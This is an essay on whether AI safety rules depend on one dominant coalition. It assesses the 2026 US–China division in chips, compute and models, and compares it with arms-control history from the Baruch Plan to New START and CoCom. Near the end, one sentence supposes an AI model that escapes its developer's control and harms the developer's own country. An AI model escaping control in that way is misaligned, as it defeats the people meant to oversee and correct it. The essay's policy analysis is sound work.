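# AI safety strategies that assume one dominant coalition, and how they hold up when the world divides into blocs

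## What it means for a safety strategy to assume one dominant coalition

Many proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe are rules, such as limits on who may buy the most powerful chips, tests that a model must pass before release, and caps on the size of training runs. A rule needs someone who can impose it, and many of these proposals assume that the United States, alone or with its allies, can do so. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the world's AI industry divides up, which is clearest in the case of chips.

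Suppose a government forbids the sale of advanced AI chips to any company that will not let inspectors test its models. If this government and its allies control all the factories that make such chips, a company that refuses cannot get the chips to train a large model, so it will probably let the inspectors in. But if a country that never agreed to the rule also has a supplier, the company can buy there instead. It trains its model a little later or at a higher price, without inspection, and its money funds the new supplier's next factory. The rule then mostly affects who sells chips to companies, rather than what those companies build.

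For the purposes of AI policy, a world is unipolar if one state or closely allied coalition can set rules that no rival can defeat or ignore. The dominant coalition is the state or alliance that a strategy expects to set and enforce those rules. A bloc is a group of states that share suppliers, standards and rules for a technology and limit their dependence on other groups. Fragmentation is the division of a technology into blocs, and it can happen in chips, models, standards or institutions without happening in all of them at once.

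The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own position and settle the main questions for everyone. A world government, a dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful machine could be one. Hardly any AI policy proposal needs anything so strong. A chip rule, for example, needs only a coalition that can prevail on chips.

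### Three situations that look alike

People use "dominance" to describe arrangements that work quite differently from one another. In the simplest, one state stands above all others. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, described something close to this as the American aim when he said, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, that American-led systems should become "the global default". A state in that position does not need other states' agreement. People who want to rely on such a state for safety do not always mention that it can also drop a safety rule whenever it likes.

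An alliance that controls a key input has more fragile power, because no member holds it alone. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and that company depends on Dutch machines. Any partner that controls an indispensable step can end the arrangement by selling to outsiders. A strategy that relies on the alliance therefore depends on its members sustaining their diplomacy through changes of government in several countries.

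Rivals can also act together towards third parties. In Brookings' collection of short essays *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim argues that the United States and China face a growing shared threat from rogue states and non-state groups, and that this should push them to act in parallel, for instance through export-control frameworks or monitoring. As a precedent, Kim cites their public pledge in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A small country that faces both powers at once may find this hard to tell apart from a unipolar world. But neither power is in charge of the other. Each keeps to the common line only as long as it prefers to, and cooperating gives neither a way to force the other.

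Ryan Hass, in the same collection, doubts that the United States has the first kind of dominance or can get it. Hass argues that American export controls are based on the assumption that Washington can set the pace of Chinese progress, and that they have instead pushed Chinese firms towards self-reliance. Hass concedes that China wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and argues only that they made the campaign bigger and faster. Hass therefore predicts that neither side will gain a decisive edge and that both will be "running side-by-side". How well that forecast has held up differs between models and the chips that run them.

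### Five conditions

How much dominance a strategy needs comes down to five conditions: chokepoint, coverage, visibility, enforcement and lead.

A chokepoint is an input that so few suppliers can make that whoever controls them can deny it to others. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on leading-edge chips. If ASML or the Dutch government blocks a sale, the chipmaker has no other supplier. A chokepoint fails when a rival learns to make the input, but it can fail earlier and less visibly if buyers smuggle the input or rent access to it abroad.

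Coverage is the share of the relevant developers or computing power that a rule binds. An American law that binds three companies covers most frontier AI development in the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts those three companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, none of which the law would bind. When coverage is poor, a rule slows the developers who accepted it and lets the others get ahead.

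Visibility is the ability to find out whether others are keeping to a rule. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI equipment. But satellite images of a building do not show which model is being trained inside. When neither side can check whether the other is complying, each has to guess, and a cautious government will guess that the other side is cheating.

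Enforcement is the ability to leave an actor worse off for breaking or refusing a rule than for following it. A supplier has this ability if it can withhold a customer's next hundred thousand chips and the customer has no other seller. Enforcement can fail without open defiance, as when a company pays the fine and carries on, or when the coalition holds back from punishing an offender because the punishment would hurt its own exporters.

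The lead is the time by which the first developer or bloc is ahead of the second. A developer with a seven-month lead can use three of those months for safety testing and still release first. If the lead is only three weeks, the same tests let a rival release first, so the developer is under very strong pressure to shorten them.

Few strategies need all five conditions. A coalition that only wants to stay ahead needs a lead and probably a chokepoint to preserve it, but it can do without coverage because it never asks its rival to agree to anything. An agreement to halt training needs broad coverage and good visibility, but it might work without a chokepoint if every party preferred the halt to the race. Publishing a good safety test for others to copy needs almost none of the five. The conditions can also partly replace one another, so a developer that cannot get chips does not need much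 monitoring, for example. Strategies therefore depend on a unipolar world to different degrees, and a claim that one does is useful when it names the condition that must hold and the layer of the technology in which it must hold.

### How divided AI is in late 2026

#### Chips

Leading-edge AI chip manufacturing still comes close to having a single source. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, estimates in its briefing *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* that Taiwan made about 90% of these chips in 2025, South Korea 6%, the United States 3%, and China 1%, with the Chinese chips made on an older process. The figures are rounded, but even a large error would leave Taiwan as the dominant manufacturer. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. The chokepoint therefore belongs to an alliance rather than to the United States alone, because most of the manufacturing is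 in Taiwan, which the United States does not govern.

China has a second source of chips in Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up by then, because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. A company that refused the imaginary chip rule at the start of this discussion could therefore turn to Huawei today, but supply would be short and the wait long.

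#### Compute

Estimates of each bloc's share of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, depend on what the estimator counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, used customs records to trace where chips end up. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. An older Epoch count of large chip clusters in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. A chart in the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), drawn from Epoch and Federal Reserve data, repeats those two figures and puts the European Union below 5% and everyone else at 5%.

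The Chinese number is the least certain of these. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* measures ownership instead, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. That estimate excludes smuggled chips, and the same page cites a separate estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

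Chinese developers also use chips in other countries that they don't own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of South China Morning Post reporting, puts the foreign cloud capacity China uses remotely at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. So a rule about who may own chips would cover a very different amount of Chinese AI work than a rule about who may rent them, even though both might be called compute controls.

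Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Inner Mongolian campus, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect the Huawei campus to stay far behind until at least 2028.

#### Models

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, despite the large gap in compute. The best-documented estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Researchers can use it to measure how long Chinese models took to reach the same level as American ones. On that measure, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, a score that OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April.

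The data behind the seven-month average end in December 2025. Epoch AI calculated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. That comparison includes models from any country, but it is a rough guide to China because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. A Mozilla report, which Tom's Hardware covered in September in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models specifically. Two months later, in the same outlet, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

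Four to nine months is a fair range for the gap in late 2026, but Epoch's index is too imprecise to give an exact figure. Its range for DeepSeek-V3.2 ran from 141.0 to 147.2, about six points, while the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. The uncertainty in that one score was equivalent to roughly five months of frontier progress, nearly as much as the gap it is used to measure.

The lead in months can also shrink without China catching up at all. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about seven points below OpenAI's best model of December 2025, and open-weight models in 2026 have scored about eight points below the closed frontier. Meanwhile, the frontier has sped up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and a year later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate of 20 points a year, an eight-point gap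 equals less than five months of progress, compared with about seven months at the earlier rate. The faster pace both helps and hurts a safety strategy, because each month contains more progress but a one-month pause also gives up more of it.

Percentages are an even worse guide. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Hass had already cited 1.7%. The two figures almost certainly use different measures, and neither can be converted into months or years.

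The gap that would remain if the leader slowed down matters more for safety than the current gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through smuggled compute, distillation, espionage and other channels. If most of China's position comes from American models, a slower American frontier would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than the current gap in months. If most of it is homegrown, China would catch up in about that time. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence may be large and it is relatively fixable. Their distinction also helps explain how a country with perhaps a seventh of America's compute stays within a few months of it, though they do not estimate the size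 of either part.

#### Blocs and third positions

Rules and institutions divided earlier than hardware did. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Within a year, Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping bodies with different members and none with authority over the rest. They expected this partly because the United States, the European Union and China had already governed the internet differently. The Americans left most decisions to companies, the Europeans regulated to protect rights, and the Chinese state kept control for itself.

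The American-led bloc is now called Pax Silica, after a State Department initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that by June 2026 it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and that 35 economies signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at its summit. Bean also lists criticisms that the initiative is non-binding, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. China has no comparably clear membership list. Its influence comes more through models that anyone can download and through talks with Washington that continue alongside the rivalry.

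Outside the two leaders, neither the European Union nor any single country has enough compute to take a third position in hardware. Middle powers can still set their own rules and supply necessary parts. The EU has its own AI Act and is home to ASML, the only supplier of the machines that the leading chipmakers need. According to Klein and Patrick, India has been looking for a regulatory model that other developing countries might adopt. But the EU and India both belong to Pax Silica, as do Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so in late 2026 a third position mostly means buying American hardware while keeping one's own law.

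The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes five planned working groups and language against economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers that does not name China. But *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group "an exclusive small circle".

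The signatories did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, points out. Citing the Financial Times, it adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign within days, while some EU members worried that Washington's broad terms would restrict their freedom to set technology policy. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily still listed nine partners. The ten original signatories did not include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, or the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

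## Arms control between rivals and within a coalition, 1946 to 2026

Arms control has mostly gone better between rivals of similar strength than when one state was far ahead, which is evidence against the view that controlling a dangerous technology takes a dominant coalition. In 1946, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb, it could not get the Soviet Union to agree to its plan for controlling atomic energy. It concluded its most detailed treaties with Moscow after the two sides had become roughly equal. Over the same decades, though, Western governments embargoed technology exports to the Soviet bloc, and the embargo did depend on an alliance of suppliers much like the one that now makes AI chips.

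### The Baruch Plan

In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the US government's wartime research, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement to prevent secret research and surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans.

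Their thinking shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons* quotes its central judgement, that a ban policed only by inspectors offered "no prospect for security". The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which Encyclopedia.com's entry *Baruch Plan* describes as the sole owner of the technology. Sole ownership would have made the inspectors' job much easier. If no government could lawfully run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found a government running one would not have to work out the plant's purpose to establish a violation.

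On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946, reprinted by Atomic Archive). Baruch had added punishments for violations. The Australian cable *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* lists the offences, which included illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the proposed authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. The United States would keep its own bombs until the whole system was working.

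Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a plan that reversed the order of steps. He proposed a treaty to ban the making and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks, according to a cable to Washington from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its only advantage first, with little means of checking what Moscow did next. The veto mattered as much as the order, because most UN members sided with Washington in 1946, and without a veto the Soviet government could expect to lose votes on punishing it.

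The commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss reported in the New York Herald Tribune (reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*) that the Soviet side still objected to losing the veto. The plan failed in the Security Council.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, concludes from Soviet documents that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. One failed plan is a small sample, but the United States had a lead that no AI developer has today and still had no means short of war to penalize refusal. The Soviet Union could refuse simply by continuing its existing bomb project.

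### The trade-off between transparency and security

Many later proposals also failed over inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own government win a war. They consider the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere, and both sides would then save the cost of an arms race.

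Their model has two states. One of them can try to arm in secret. The other watches, and can either reward restraint or respond with sanctions, counter-arming or war. Leaving out the discount that both states put on the future, a deal without inspectors holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheating state gains from having the new weapon instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

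Suppose, purely for illustration, that S is 8, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the deal holds as long as the watching state would detect a failed effort at least about 17% of the time. If a cheat can develop the technology twice as fast, so that the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required detection rate roughly triples to 53%.

Inspections increase transparency, but they also increase what the inspecting state could gain by attacking. Past some point, that state would gain more by attacking with the help of what its inspectors have learned than by keeping the agreement. Any agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state is unsafe. If deterring cheating requires more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would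 prefer one.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case, with the most lopsided balance of power. The United States and its allies had defeated Iraq, kept it under sanctions and could bomb it when they chose. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once the sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was meanwhile supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors mostly at the palaces and the Special Security Office. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

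Coercion disarmed Iraq for a time, but it could not produce proof of disarmament that both sides could accept. American dominance was part of the reason, because the United States could not credibly promise to ignore what inspectors saw. An AI strategy that relies on one coalition to inspect everyone else would run into the same problem with any government the coalition wanted replaced.

### Agreements limited to what each side could see

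During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the Moscow–Washington hotline, which began working that August. The agreement was easy to keep and needed no inspection, because neither side gave anything up and so neither had a reason to cheat. The hotline is the obvious model for proposed AI incident channels between Washington and Beijing.

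The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963 and agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Aircraft that sampled the air for fallout could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside the country responsible, but seismic stations could not yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. The Americans had come down to seven inspections a year, but the Soviets would accept only two or three. The treaty therefore covered only tests that could be detected from outside, by methods that later became known as national technical means.

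The test ban reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. After 1963, the two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than in all the years before. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

Limits on missiles took another decade. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they signed SALT I, which capped launchers for long-range missiles, and verified it without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives more weight to military missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads with the same boosters, so analysts could not tell them apart in photographs. By 1971 the military missiles sat in underground silos, and the space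 rockets had grown larger and kept to well-known launch sites. The two accounts are compatible, because better sensors help only when the permitted and forbidden versions of a technology look different from outside.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promised not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States found it easy to sign because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

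The Soviet government helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but could not confirm them until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, when the convention had been in force for 17 years.

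Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without reliably catching violators. The trade-off between transparency and security was at its most severe here, and this time an open society refused inspections.

#### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 is the best evidence that careful design can ease the trade-off. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not track these missiles because they were small and moved on trucks. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", and Moscow refused. American officials then realised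 they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that made stealth aircraft and other secret equipment.

In the second round, according to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans asked for continuous access to only one production facility. They devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles made there. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its own military objected to inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

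Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned, which left each side less able to check the other's compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. American officials complained about Russian cheating and about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned.

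### Collusion behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

While the treaties described so far mostly restrained the two superpowers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, mainly restrained everybody else. It recognised five nuclear powers, and the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. Nearly every country has since joined. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s.

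Coe and Vaynman's earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), attributes this to cooperation between the two rivals. The Americans had learned from France, and the Soviets from China, that an ally with its own bomb becomes an awkward ally. Both could gain by stopping the spread, but neither wanted to take on the burden of pressing its allies while the other let its own allies arm, so they acted together. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the result was part cartel and part bargain. Most states complied willingly, partly because they expected the superpowers to keep their neighbours from arming too, and this left few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce. The article tests this against a data set of how Washington and Moscow reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and concludes that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

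The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), is not fully persuaded by Coe and Vaynman and argues that they overstate the importance of France and China. In his account, strategic parity had made both superpowers vulnerable, which pushed them to accept the status quo and stabilise Europe, and Moscow cared above all about keeping the bomb out of West German hands. Nuti disputes the superpowers' motives more than whether they cooperated. If he is right, though, their cooperation came from a particular danger and balance of power, and rivals without them may not collude.

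Bell and colleagues (2023), in *The Washington Quarterly*, come closer to the view that arms control needs a dominant power. They attribute the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's military, economic and civilian nuclear power, and to a domestic consensus that made its commitments credible. In the 1970s, American pressure stopped allies such as South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for their defence, from developing nuclear weapons. But the United States had no such hold over Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. Each superpower was dominant within its own bloc, and the non-proliferation treaty worked because both used that dominance for the same purpose.

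The Cold War rivals also shared control over the supply of nuclear technology. A country that wants a bomb needs uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing, and few states could export the equipment. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without such a supplier cartel, more sellers enter the market and compete harder for customers, and warns that the conditions for suppressing that competition may be weakening.

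States accepted IAEA inspections, usually called safeguards, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about anything else. Vaynman and Volpe describe West German officials in 1967 worrying that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors. The officials saw no wider military risk, though, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb project. But safeguards focused on sites that a government had declared, which left a large gap. Iraq, an NPT member, hid much of its nuclear programme until the Gulf War.

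Patricia Kim hopes Washington and Beijing will take parallel action on AI, which would be close to what Coe and Vaynman describe. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 Quincy Institute brief, warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the nuclear version of this arrangement.

### The end of New START

The last treaty limit on American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, capped each at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

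President Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year. In January, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) pointed out that expiry would leave the two countries with neither binding limits nor a successor under negotiation for the first time since the early 1970s. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February without an American reply to Putin's offer. Hours later, according to DW, President Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new and better one. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

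Those six months passed without a treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

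New START ended even though the United States and Russia could still count each other's missiles by satellite. They have lost the treaty's inspections, data and standing forum for complaints, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative expects this to encourage each to plan for the worst. But the larger problem is that the two governments do not want the same treaty. Trump wants China included. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, and as that arsenal grows, a two-party limit becomes less useful to Washington. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that how verification is designed matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

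American sceptics doubt that a new treaty would help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States rarely acts when an opponent cheats because it is so keen to protect the arms control process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States withdrew five years after alleging a violation. Vaynman is more hopeful. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can create opportunities for agreements between adversaries.

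### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments could withhold their own technology without Soviet consent. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body in Paris with no founding treaty. By the end, its 17 members were most of the NATO countries plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others.

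The unanimity rule gave the United States a veto over its allies' exports, which it used often. The allies put up with this partly because they depended on American aid and protection. As Europe recovered, its governments pushed for shorter lists, and in 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter controls on trade with China.

The best-known breach came in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler equipment that the rules allowed. A man who had worked on the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted the company's denial and dropped the matter. The affair became public only in 1987, after American pressure. How much the machines helped is uncertain,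 because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

CoCom had no inspectors and no power to punish violations, so it relied on each member to police its own companies. The serious penalty for Toshiba Machine came from the US Congress, which in 1988 banned imports from the company for three years. CoCom's embargo depended on the size of the American market and on allies' willingness to accept such penalties and remain members.

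CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has common control lists but no veto over sales. Each member decides for itself what to export and tells the others about certain refusals and sales. Russia was a founding member and can block additions to the lists, since members change them by consensus. China does not belong. The San Francisco Declaration is weaker still because it has no common list. Current American chip controls depend much more on US law and on persuading a few governments that host key suppliers.

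### Which conditions the agreements needed

| Agreement | Conditions it needed | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Coverage, visibility and enforcement, all against great powers | Never took effect |
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Chokepoint, coverage of suppliers, enforcement among allies | Lasted 45 years, with leaks |
| Hotline, 1963 | None | Still in use |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Visibility from outside, coverage of the main testers | Superpowers complied and tested underground |
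| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | All but a lead, supplied by rivals acting together | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Visibility and enforcement | Had neither, and the Soviet Union broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Visibility through inspectors, coverage of both rivals | Ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Visibility, coverage of both rivals | Expired in 2026 |

None of the agreements between the superpowers required one of them to have a lead, and a lead may even have made agreement harder. If the Soviet Union had built more missiles than SALT I allowed, the United States could have built more too, and the prospect of that race deterred violations. Such deterrence works only if each side detects a violation in time to respond, so visibility between rivals replaced much of the force that a dominant power would otherwise have needed to enforce an agreement. CoCom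 was the exception, since it needed both a chokepoint and a leading member that could discipline the rest.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about arms control for AI. They sort technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Across 24 military technologies, they found that arms control had the worst record where the uses look alike and the technology is everywhere. This "dead zone" includes drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but the technology is confined to a few sites, so states could accept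 inspections. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities.

Their evidence is weaker for limits on compute than for limits on military AI. They excluded technologies that serve only as components of weapons, giving the microprocessor as an example, so their data contain no attempts to limit chips. Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are few, expensive and visible from space. But an enrichment plant makes one product that inspectors can measure, while a data centre can train a weapons model one week and run an online shop the next. It is still unclear whether technical verification can narrow that difference.

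Time is a bigger difference. A battleship took years to build, and American scientists in 1944 could count on a lead of years, but in AI the lead is only months. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a technology that a cheat can develop quickly needs closer monitoring, which makes states feel unsafe. AI violations are also harder to reverse. Inspectors watched workers cut up and burn INF missiles, but a thief or a dishonest government can copy a model's parameters onto a few disks, and no inspector can confirm that the last copy is gone.

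AI also has far more commercial value than a nuclear warhead, and mostly belongs to companies. Coe and Vaynman mention in passing that the powers of the 1920s could have made limits on land forces easy to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but no country would have accepted the economic damage. A halt to all large training runs would also be easier to verify, because inspectors would not have to judge what a run was for, but it would do similar damage to the civilian economy.

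Arms control could be easier for AI than for nuclear weapons because a model that escapes control could harm its developer's own country first, whereas a warhead threatens mainly the other side. A government might therefore keep some safety rules whether or not its rival did. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to count on this, since it continued for another decade after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens.

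## How the internet divided and what stayed shared

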